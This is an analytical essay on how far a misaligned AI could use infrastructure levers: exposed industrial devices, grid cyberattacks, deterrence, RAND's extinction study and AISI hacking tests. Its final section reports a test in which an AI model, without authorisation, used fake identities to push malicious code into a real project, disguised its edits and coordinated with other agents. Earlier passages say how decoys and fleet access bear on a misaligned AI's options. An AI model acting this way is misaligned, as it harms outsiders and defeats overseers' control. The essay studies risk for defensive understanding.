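A scanner tries to connect to every IPv4 address on the internet. A crude scan counts a device as industrial if it accepts connections on a numbered port that an industrial protocol normally uses. A better scan also sends a greeting in that protocol and counts the device only if it answers correctly. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) used the better method for 17 protocols. The crude method would have found about 23 times as many addresses, because unrelated services often use the same ports.

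Counts of exposed devices also depend heavily on how the devices are defined. Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, compared three scanning services that reported 61,700, 111,100 and 237,200 devices at the same time. The highest figure fell to 106,200 when he counted only devices using common industrial protocols. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026) gives a figure of nearly 20 million "OT-related devices" (OT, or operational technology, includes industrial control systems). That figure must include many devices that the other scanning services would not count as industrial controllers.

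Addresses are also a poor way to track individual devices. Only 68 per cent of the addresses that Mladenov and colleagues classed as real in January 2024 were still on their list in April, mostly because internet providers reassign addresses. A service that counts every address it finds in a month may therefore count one device several times.

### Correcting for decoys

Security researchers run *honeypots*, decoys that imitate industrial devices and record what intruders do. Mladenov and colleagues looked for three main signs of a decoy: an address in a commercial data centre, where a factory controller would be out of place; unusually many open services; and replies that match known decoy software. They took six snapshots over about a year.

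| Snapshot | All industrial addresses | Probably real | Likely decoys | Decoy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 125,902 | 110,217 | 15,685 | 12% |
| March 2024 | 134,056 | 118,469 | 15,587 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 139,876 | 119,534 | 20,342 | 15% |
| August 2024 | 130,683 | 109,871 | 20,812 | 16% |
| October 2024 | 136,783 | 107,943 | 28,840 | 21% |
| January 2025 | 156,630 | 116,764 | 39,866 | 25% |

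The raw count rose 24 per cent over the year, but the number of probably real devices rose only 6 per cent. Mladenov and colleagues say the real total rose continuously, although their figures fell between April and October.

Even 6 per cent may be too high. A single debugging protocol accounts for most of the change. Decoys using it increased from 3,476 to 26,228, and devices using it that were classed as probably real increased from 2,868 to 8,669. That second increase, 5,801, is nearly as large as the increase for all protocols together (6,547). With decoys multiplying this fast, the method has probably counted some of them as real devices, so the number of real devices may hardly have grown.

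The method did well in the checks that were possible. It recognised two decoys set up by the researchers, and a large energy company in northern Europe confirmed that a device the researchers had classed as real was genuine and that the company had exposed it by accident. But nobody can check all 150,000 addresses this way, and *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) warns that automatic filters may miss some decoys and remove some real devices.

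Decoys make it harder to count the real industrial devices online, but they help defenders. In January 2025, about one in four addresses that seemed to belong to an industrial device may have been a decoy that recorded its visitors. An AI that searched the internet indiscriminately for controllers would therefore be likely to reveal itself.

### What other counts show

Longer series show a larger rise, but most of it happened several years ago. In data from two services, Kopriva found about 30,000 more devices in April 2024 than in May 2021. In Shodan, one of the two, the count rose soon after May 2021 and then stayed near 100,000. Kopriva did not correct for decoys, though he thought there were many more than the few hundred labeled as such.

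The scanning company Censys (2026) reports an average of 134,000 exposed industrial hosts in early 2026, about 4 per cent more than in 2024. Its original figure, which Cybersecurity Dive reported, was 138,000, an increase of 7 per cent. Censys lowered it in August after deciding that some of the devices were probably not real.

| Data | Earlier count | Latest count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shodan, from Kopriva | 80,800 (May 2021) | 111,100 (April 2024) | +38% |
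| Mladenov and colleagues, without decoys | 110,217 (January 2024) | 116,764 (January 2025) | +6% |
| Censys | 129,000 (2024) | 134,000 (early 2026) | +4% |

*2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026), by the security company Bitsight, reports that the number of exposed addresses peaked in January 2025 and stayed around 170,000 for the rest of the year. Bitsight had expected much faster growth. Its earlier report, *The Unforgivable Exposure of ICS/OT*, found a 12 per cent rise in 2024 and a trend towards 200,000 addresses a month in 2025. Companies that sell protection benefit from alarming numbers, so a flat count from one of them is fairly credible.

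### What a visible device controls

Most devices visible on the internet could not cause a disaster. Censys found 40,000 exposed systems in the United States in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 40,000 Internet-Exposed ICS Devices Found in US* (2024). More than half probably controlled building functions such as heating. Roughly 18,000 controlled industrial systems, but an industrial system may run only a single pump.

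Attacks on small devices can still cause serious disruption. In July 2026, American authorities warned that intruders were locking water companies out of their exposed controllers. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports incidents in at least seven states, with boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. These incidents were hard on the affected communities but fell far short of a catastrophe.

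About 70 per cent of exposed industrial hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, often at unstaffed sites such as pump houses and substations. A researcher who finds such a host may be able to identify only the phone company, which has no authority over the equipment, so warnings often fail to reach the owner. Direct contact may not help either. Mladenov and colleagues wrote to four German industrial plants, and after 90 days none had replied and the controllers were still online.

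### Meters, solar panels and batteries

Remote control has spread much faster among small electrical devices. Smart meters grew from a small minority of American electricity meters in 2010 to a large majority by the early 2020s, and many can disconnect a home on command. The world's solar capacity nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024. Solar panels need an *inverter* to convert their direct current into the alternating current the grid uses, and manufacturers commonly monitor and update inverters and home batteries over the internet. But solar capacity is only a rough guide to how much can be controlled remotely, because some installations have no internet connection and others only send data out.

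Wind and solar farms also need fewer people on site than the coal-fired power stations they often replace. In Poland, the substations that connect these farms to the grid typically have no staff, and operators manage them remotely. It is harder to measure how common this has become elsewhere. The share of exposed industrial devices that are on consumer and mobile networks has barely changed in two and a half years, but it is at best a rough proxy for unstaffed sites.

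Remote control makes grids safer in some ways. After the 2025 blackout in Spain, small solar plants that nobody could control made it harder to restore power. A manufacturer can also fix a fault in a whole fleet of inverters with one update, but anyone who took over the update system could reach the whole fleet too.

### The attack on Poland's energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national response team, compares the attacks to arson because they were purely destructive. The team later disclosed that the intruders had also attacked a smaller plant that heats 50,000 people's homes.

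| Target | What the intruders did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Damaged equipment that linked the farms to the grid operator | The operator lost contact and remote control, but the farms kept generating |
| Large heat-and-power plant | Launched software that destroys data | Security software blocked it |
| Smaller heat-and-power plant | Stopped several controllers | A turbine and a water treatment system shut down briefly, but customers kept their heat and electricity |

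The power stayed on partly because wind turbines and solar panels can keep generating without instructions from the grid operator. The intruders had enough access that they might also have stopped generation. But CERT Polska assessed that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. The reserves that grids keep under the N−1 criterion can usually cover a loss of that size.

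Staff at the smaller plant reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting while the intruders were still in the network. At an unstaffed site, this work would have had to wait for a crew.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the intruders reached the smaller plant by breaking into a wind farm and crossing from there over a private mobile network that the grid operator managed. The plant's device on that network was not exposed to the internet, so an internet scan would have missed it. Any device on the network could contact any other. CERT Polska found that this arrangement was common in Poland and believes it is common abroad.

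Attackers usually reach industrial systems indirectly. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* cites research in which more than 70 per cent of attacks on these systems began in ordinary company networks. Internet scans are therefore a poor measure of how reachable the most important plants are, since their owners usually keep dangerous equipment off the public internet. Attackers may still be able to reach a plant with no visible devices, perhaps through a harmless-looking wind farm.

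The smaller plant's owner first blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time. Investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened. The delay is reassuring in that a victim who suspects an accident is unlikely to retaliate, but it would also give an intruder, human or AI, more time to try again elsewhere.

### How much authority AI has over equipment

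CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint publication by security agencies from seven countries, describes how operators typically use AI. Close to the machinery, they mostly use narrow predictive models to look for early signs of faults, forecast maintenance or recommend actions to staff. Some modern controllers also run small models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state, so AI already has a little direct control. Large language models usually run on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

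The agencies want to keep it roughly that way. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and that operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They also want operators to be able to return every AI-enabled process to ordinary automation or manual control.

The agencies' most useful advice against a misaligned AI is to send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way in. An AI that receives only copies of sensor readings can still give bad advice, but it can't open a valve. Human approval is a weaker protection, because problems can escalate before an operator notices them. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. That skill protected customers of the smaller Polish plant.

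The guidance is voluntary. It gives examples of AI use but no adoption rates, so it can't show how quickly operators are handing control to AI. Operators may also acquire AI without seeking it, because manufacturers increasingly build it into industrial devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to insist on being able to turn the AI features off.

Censys found AI tools exposed at more than 294,000 internet addresses in 2026, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. These are mostly general tools for running language models and building agents, and an exposed tool doesn't necessarily control any machinery.

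### More devices, or more harm from each?

The number of devices that people can operate from a distance has clearly grown, slowly for industrial controllers on the open internet and quickly for meters, inverters and batteries. There is little evidence that the typical device can do more harm than before. Many of the new devices can do less harm, because a home inverter controls a few kilowatts and an old power station's control room controlled hundreds of thousands.

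However, the harm someone could do from a single point of access has probably grown. Suppose, in a made-up example, that one company can send commands to 400,000 home inverters of 5 kilowatts each. At full output, they would supply 2,000 megawatts, about as much generation as disconnected at the start of Spain's 2025 grid collapse. A grid might cope with losing that much if it were otherwise stable.

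An intruder in the company's control system might need to succeed only once to take over all 400,000 inverters, while defenders would probably notice someone attacking them one at a time long before the end. Operators can reduce this danger by limiting how many devices one command can affect and by making devices ignore commands that would endanger the grid. An ordinary job managing such a fleet would be far more useful to a misaligned AI than a list of every exposed controller on the internet.

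## Why have capable people so rarely used these levers?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and skilled hackers have been breaking into power grids for more than a decade, yet nobody has used nuclear weapons or access to a grid to cause a global catastrophe. Sceptics can reasonably conclude that these levers are harder to use, or less attractive, than the argument about weak AI assumes. If so many capable people have failed or never tried, there seems little reason to expect a weak AI to succeed.

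How much this counts against the argument depends on why people have so rarely used these levers. If the levers are very hard to use, a weak AI would face the same difficulty. If people could have used them but didn't want to, their restraint is a poor guide to what an AI with other aims would do. Four explanations are plausible: few people want mass death, attackers expect to suffer themselves, the attacks are difficult, and some of those who have access are saving that access for later.

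### Few people want mass death

Most violent groups want something that mass death would not give them, such as territory, money or a change of government. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented exception. It began as a yoga studio in 1980s Tokyo and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert, then taught that only they would survive it, and finally decided that they should bring it about. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces that decision to the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

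Very few groups have tried anything similar. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, knew of no other group that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. Bleek counts only one comparable case since, the anthrax letters posted to American journalists and politicians in 2001. But these counts include only attempts that somebody noticed. When Aum's neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's nerve gas attack in 1995.

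Moral inhibitions seem to have done little to stop the cult's core members, about a dozen of whom personally carried out its attacks. They first hid an accidental death, then murdered individuals, and later tried to kill crowds, and each crime made it harder for them to leave.

Few capable people share Asahara's destructive aims, which probably explains much of why these levers have so rarely been used. This offers little reassurance about misaligned AI, because nobody knows how common such aims would be among AI systems.

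### Self-interest and deterrence

The states that control the most destructive levers also have the most to lose. A government that starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation, and even a victor would have to live with the destruction. States had 70,000 nuclear warheads at the Cold War's peak, as Bostrom notes, but none fired one at an enemy.

Fear of retaliation is only part of the explanation. The United States lost a long war against North Vietnam, which had no nuclear weapons, without using its own. American leaders may have worried about how the Soviet Union and China would respond, but moral revulsion and the fear of setting a precedent probably mattered too.

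Self-interest restrains criminals as well. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 had no reason to break the payment system, because that would have made the stolen money harder to spend.

An attack can spread back to the attacker's own country. In June 2017 Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine. It also reached organisations in 65 countries, including Russia's own state oil company, according to Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma*. Four months later Sandworm released a successor, BadRabbit, which used much of the same code. BadRabbit's damage was reversible, and it could not spread automatically and hit only about 200 targets. The United States did not impose sanctions over NotPetya until the following year, so Sandworm seems to have wanted tighter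 limits before anyone had punished it.

Punishment has done less to stop smaller attacks. Sandworm cut off power in Ukraine again in 2022, after the sanctions and American charges against six Russian officers. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that the United States has no credible deterrent against Chinese hacking. Deterrence therefore seems to limit the severity of states' attacks more than it prevents them.

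### Aum's biological programme

Aum had the motive and no longer worried about the consequences, so its failures are good evidence of how difficult such attacks are. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. From 1990 the cult repeatedly released what it believed were biological weapons, some of them near American naval bases and Japan's parliament. As far as anyone knows, these releases harmed no one. Several members accidentally exposed themselves to the material and stayed well.

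A team led by the former US navy secretary Richard Danzig interviewed members of the cult, some of them on death row, for CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Bleek, who draws on these interviews, thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous form of either agent it tried, and would probably have failed at a later stage if it had. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

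The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, which was still nowhere near the apocalypse Asahara wanted.

Fear of discovery also hindered the cult. It avoided legitimate suppliers because investigators might have traced its purchases. When police arrested three of its leaders for land fraud in 1990, the others expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities. They did not revive the biological programme until 1992, more than a year later.

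Aum is not a fair test of what a capable group could do. Bleek blames its failure about equally on bungling and the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be more competent. The cult also kept trying after every failure, and a misaligned AI might do the same.

### The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Sandworm is far more skilled than Aum was, and it has cut off electricity in Ukraine three times.

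| Date | Preparation | Known effect | Time without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 19 months | About 225,000 customers of three regional companies | Up to 6 hours |
| December 2016 | 31 months | About 203 megawatts lost in and around Kyiv, with no count of customers | 75 minutes |
| October 2022 | About 4 months | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The customer figure for 2015 comes from CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. Maschmeyer gives 230,000 people, but a customer is often a whole household, so the true number may have been about twice as high. The accidental blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025 cut off roughly a hundred times even that higher number.

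In 2015 the intruders struck all three companies within half an hour and then wiped computers to slow the recovery. Staff restored the power by operating equipment manually. Maschmeyer adds that every company had found signs of the intrusion months earlier and had done nothing about them. So the attackers were lucky to get as far as they did.

For the second attack, Sandworm spent another year building software that could in theory have damaged equipment permanently. The attempt to cause that damage failed because of a basic mistake. The power company had also learned from the 2015 attack and switched to manual control much faster.

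The third attack, in 2022, happened during a wave of Russian missile strikes. The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) reports that Mandiant, the security company that investigated, could not separate the effects of the hacking from those of the missiles. Missile and drone strikes that autumn often left millions of people without water or heating, far more people than any of the hacks had affected. But the 2022 attackers used simpler, more general tools and needed much less time, so the long preparations of 2015 and 2016 may no longer be typical.

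The United States may have caused a similar outage on 3 January 2026, when Caracas lost power during the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. American officials said hackers cut the power, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, but CyberScoop reports that photographs and videos suggest other military action also contributed. Either way, the blackout served a limited military purpose, and a government that wanted to govern or trade with Venezuela afterwards had no reason to destroy its grid.

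### Why hacking tends to disappoint

The best-known attack on industrial equipment used Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued almost the opposite of the common view that Stuxnet proved a few clever programmers could now cripple a state.

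Lindsay argues that cyberweapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, because turning a software flaw into reliable physical damage is complicated. Stuxnet took about five years to develop. The same complexity makes defence easier than people often assume. He also finds that states are most attracted to cyberattacks when deterrence is working. A state that fears the consequences of open force may choose a quiet attack instead, and it then has good reason to keep that attack limited.

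Maschmeyer's theory is more general. He argues that hackers have to trade off three things:

- **Speed** is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect.
- **Intensity** combines how badly the attack hurts each target with how many targets it reaches.
- **Control** covers both the victim's systems and the consequences of the attack.

Hackers rely on secrecy and on machines that belong to someone else. They need time to learn how those machines work, and if they hurry or attack many targets, they are more likely to make mistakes or lose control of the damage. Improving an attack's speed, scale or control therefore usually makes the other two worse. NotPetya took six months to prepare and spread out of control, while BadRabbit took twelve months and stayed under control but achieved very little.

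The grid attacks fit this theory less well, because the 2016 attack took a year longer than the one before and did less harm. Maschmeyer still classes it as more intense because he counts the damage its software could have done. His evidence is also limited to five operations in one conflict, four of them by the same group. Healey objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that the theory leaves out several factors that make hacking more useful than Maschmeyer allows. Maschmeyer replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that the trade-offs constrain attackers most when a goal is important and urgent. They would presumably constrain an attacker with no deadline less.

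An attacker that wanted only destruction would also have less to lose by giving up control of the consequences. Russia had companies and a reputation to protect when NotPetya spread, and a misaligned AI might have neither. It would still need control over the machinery, which Sandworm lacked in 2016. Maschmeyer's theory therefore gives less reason to expect restraint from such an AI if it targets thousands of ordinary computers than if it targets a particular power station. But even NotPetya, an uncontrolled attack, fell far short of a catastrophe, reducing Ukraine's output by only about 0.5 per cent in 2017.

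### Access that attackers are saving

Some attackers may already have the access they need and be waiting for a reason to use it. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they say works for the Chinese government. According to CISA (2024), the group was positioning itself inside American infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt or destroy services in a major crisis or conflict. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the intrusions to mid-2021 and connects them with a possible war over Taiwan. China denies responsibility.

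The intrusions have continued. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that security researchers at Black Lotus Labs have notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy, transport and emergency services. The researchers do not think they have found every victim. Volt Typhoon hides its activity behind hijacked devices that it constantly replaces, a method it relied on more heavily after American authorities broke up another of its networks in early 2024.

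A state in this position has reason to wait. An attack would expose its access and prompt the victims to remove it, so an attack in peacetime would waste access that would be valuable in a war. If this explanation is right, the lack of attacks since 2021 reflects China's incentives and is very weak evidence about its ability.

They don't prove that the ability exists, either. CISA describes access to ordinary computer networks, which may be a long way from the equipment that controls a grid or a water supply. Before the 2015 attack in Ukraine, Sandworm took about five months to get from its first foothold to the control systems, and another fourteen months to learn how to operate them. Nobody has published good evidence of how far Volt Typhoon has got. Volt Typhoon also has a state's money and staff, which a weak AI acting alone would lack. But if a government gave an AI agent the job of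 maintaining this access, the agent wouldn't have to break in.

### How little a clean record proves

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945. If an event has not happened in n trials, the upper 95 per cent bound on its chance in each trial is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the chance of nuclear use is p each year, the chance of n years in a row without it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest p that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of such a record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. For 81 years, that is 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year.

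This is an upper bound and not an estimate, but it is a high one. Much lower risks would also be frightening over a lifetime:

| True chance of nuclear use each year | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of at least one use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |

The clean record is therefore not very surprising if the risk is 1 per cent a year, and it barely helps us tell that risk from one ten times lower. Records for other levers are even shorter. The first confirmed attack on a power grid was eleven years ago, and by the same calculation, done exactly, the chance of an attack that causes a catastrophe could be as high as about 24 per cent a year. Almost everyone believes the risk is lower than that, but they believe it because of how grids fail and recover, and the number of years without a catastrophe adds very little evidence.

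The calculation also wrongly assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. The Cuban missile crisis made 1962 far more dangerous than most years, and a change in technology or leadership can alter the risk for decades. The record is also biased, because only people who survived can study it.

A more serious problem for the objection is that almost none of those 81 years included a misaligned AI with access to a lever. The record shows how people behaved, given their fears and limits, and it is relevant to AI only to the extent that the same fears and limits would restrain an AI.

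### Which restraints would carry over

Restraints that depend on an attacker's abilities or on other people's vigilance would hold back a misaligned AI much more reliably than those that depend on what the attacker cares about.

| Restraint | Effect on people so far | Would it restrain a misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | Strong against nuclear attack, weaker against hacking | Partly. It has no cities or family to lose, but it may want to avoid being shut down or retrained |
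| Dependence on society | Strong for states and thieves | Probably for now, if its aims require working power and computers |
| Moral revulsion | Strong for most people, weak among Aum's leaders | Unreliably, because training may have failed in exactly this respect |
| Skill limits | Strong. They stopped Aum's biological programme and helped to keep Ukraine's blackouts short | Yes for physical work, but less for hacking as AI improves |
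| Risk of discovery | Moderate. It delayed Aum, and Volt Typhoon goes to great lengths to hide | Yes while it prepares, but much less once an attack can succeed before anyone responds |

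## What would an AI need to use a lever, and do present systems have it?

What an AI could do with a destructive lever depends on its skill, access, permissions and help from people. *Skill* is what the AI can do, such as find a flaw in software or write a convincing message. *Access* means the channels through which it can act, such as an internet connection, a password or a link to a valve. *Permission* is what its operators have authorised it to do through those channels. *Help* is anything people do for it, willingly or because it has deceived them. The best AI systems of late 2026 are very skilled at hacking and persuasion, so limits on access, permission and help now matter more than they did.

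An AI with access to a system may not have permission to do everything that access makes possible, just as a night cleaner may have keys to every office in a bank without being allowed to open a filing cabinet. Operators can enforce an AI's permissions with software that rejects forbidden commands, or they can just tell the AI what not to do. Instructions alone are a poor defence against a misaligned AI because it may not follow them.

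*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a similar division. It concentrates on what people decide when they deploy an AI: its task and surroundings, its "affordances" (roughly, its access) and its permissions. It mostly leaves aside the AI's capabilities and its inclination to misuse them, because researchers understand both poorly. It recommends giving an AI only the permissions its task requires, and warns that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 also treats an AI's capabilities and its deployment environment as separate factors.

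A less capable system with wide permissions can therefore be more dangerous than a more capable one without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a water company uses two misaligned AI systems. The first handles billing and is excellent at hacking. It has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into the pump controls and, once inside, an 80 per cent chance of working out how to do serious damage, so its overall chance is 8 per cent. The second is less capable, with only a 30 per cent chance of working out how to do serious damage, but it already runs the pumps, so its overall chance is also 30 per cent. The company would reduce its risk more by removing the second system's access to the pumps than by replacing the first with a weaker model.

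### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND examined what an AI would need to cause human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate warming of the climate.

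ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND found nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause extinction and thought pandemics a bigger threat. Even a severe nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. RAND still took seriously the possibility that an AI might bring about a nuclear war, either by deceiving people with authority over the weapons or by gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems. A pandemic could also leave survivors, since a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive. An AI trying to make the planet uninhabitable through warming would have to arrange the production of enormous quantities of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and hide this for long enough.

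RAND concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction:

- It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection.
- It would have to keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer, who made his case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, considers pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom.

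Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. An event that only just met Bostrom's threshold would leave 85 per cent of people alive. An AI could cause one without tracking down survivors or outlasting the people who maintain it, and it might do so while pursuing some other goal. Of the items on RAND's list, only control of physical systems and the ability to deceive people clearly still apply. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND thought AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. RAND's doubts about extinction are therefore compatible with the weak-AI argument, and its conditions for devastation are mostly about access and permission.

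The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. It argued that a superintelligence would not limit itself to the three methods RAND considered. It also would not have to kill everyone directly, because it could take control first and bring about extinction later, at any speed. The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its nine million people, or roughly 0.01 per cent.

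The example is weak because German troops were already fighting in the Netherlands and were able to occupy it, whereas a weak AI that blacked out a country would have no army to send. People also often refuse to surrender. The Blitz killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain, several times the share of the population killed in the Dutch example, and Britain fought on. The point about unknown methods can't be tested, since no list of scenarios would ever be long enough. It also concerns superintelligence, and a weak AI has to use levers that people already know about. The Observatory has a stronger argument when it says that RAND's findings on nuclear weapons are hardly comforting, because RAND ruled them out as an extinction threat but didn't rule out a nuclear war.

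### Hacking simulated networks

The best public evidence on AI's hacking skill comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that builds simulated networks and has AI models try to break into them.

| Simulated network | What it imitates | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
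| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial controls | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A company with stronger security | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

The results for the first two networks come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The models began with a foothold inside each network, and nobody was defending the networks. In April, AISI had found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. An updated version of the same model completed it a few weeks later, so an operator can't assume that a system it has tested will have the same abilities after an update.

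Zero Energy was a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers did not plant a route for an intruder to find, so OpenAI's two models had to discover their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

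AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Twelve successes without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22 per cent, by the same calculation used for the record of nuclear non-use. The result is still impressive, but a real company might notice the intruder during those five hours.

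The low cost matters more than the perfect score. If watchful defenders stopped 99 in 100 attempts and each attempt cost $50, an AI would expect to spend only about $5,000 per success. Exposure would be a much bigger problem for the AI than the money, because 99 defenders would have seen an attack and could warn everyone else.

Safeguards on closed models don't restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

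### AI-assisted intrusions at real operators

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified hacker used Claude and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government bodies. The best-documented intrusion was at the water utility in Monterrey. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the hacker and improved it during the intrusion. The hacker had been looking for data to steal until Claude identified a gateway to the utility's industrial systems and explained its importance. The hacker then told Claude to attack the gateway. Claude tried to guess the passwords but failed because the utility had chosen strong ones. Investigators found no sign that the hacker ever saw the systems behind the gateway.

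Help Net Security argues that most attackers on industrial plants have lacked engineering knowledge, and that AI is starting to supply it. Its comparison of two attacks in Israel supports the first claim. At a food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a programming error, and its developers had never finished the part meant to do the damage.

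The Monterrey intrusion is weaker evidence for the second half. Claude recognised an important device on a network, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know what a gateway is, but ordinary passwords stopped it before it had to show that it could operate or damage a water system. A human also directed the intrusion, so it shows what AI adds to a criminal's abilities but very little about what an AI would do alone.

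### The July 2026 incident

An AI attacked real people without orders in July 2026, during one of AISI's tests. AISI was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and left internet access on so that the models could download tools.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

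In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

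The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

Mythos 5 had the skill, and AISI had given it the access. Nobody had authorised an attack on outsiders, but nobody had explicitly forbidden one either, because AISI had not thought that necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable by permitted means. That explains only part of the behaviour, since Mythos 5 sometimes did the same thing with the correct instructions.

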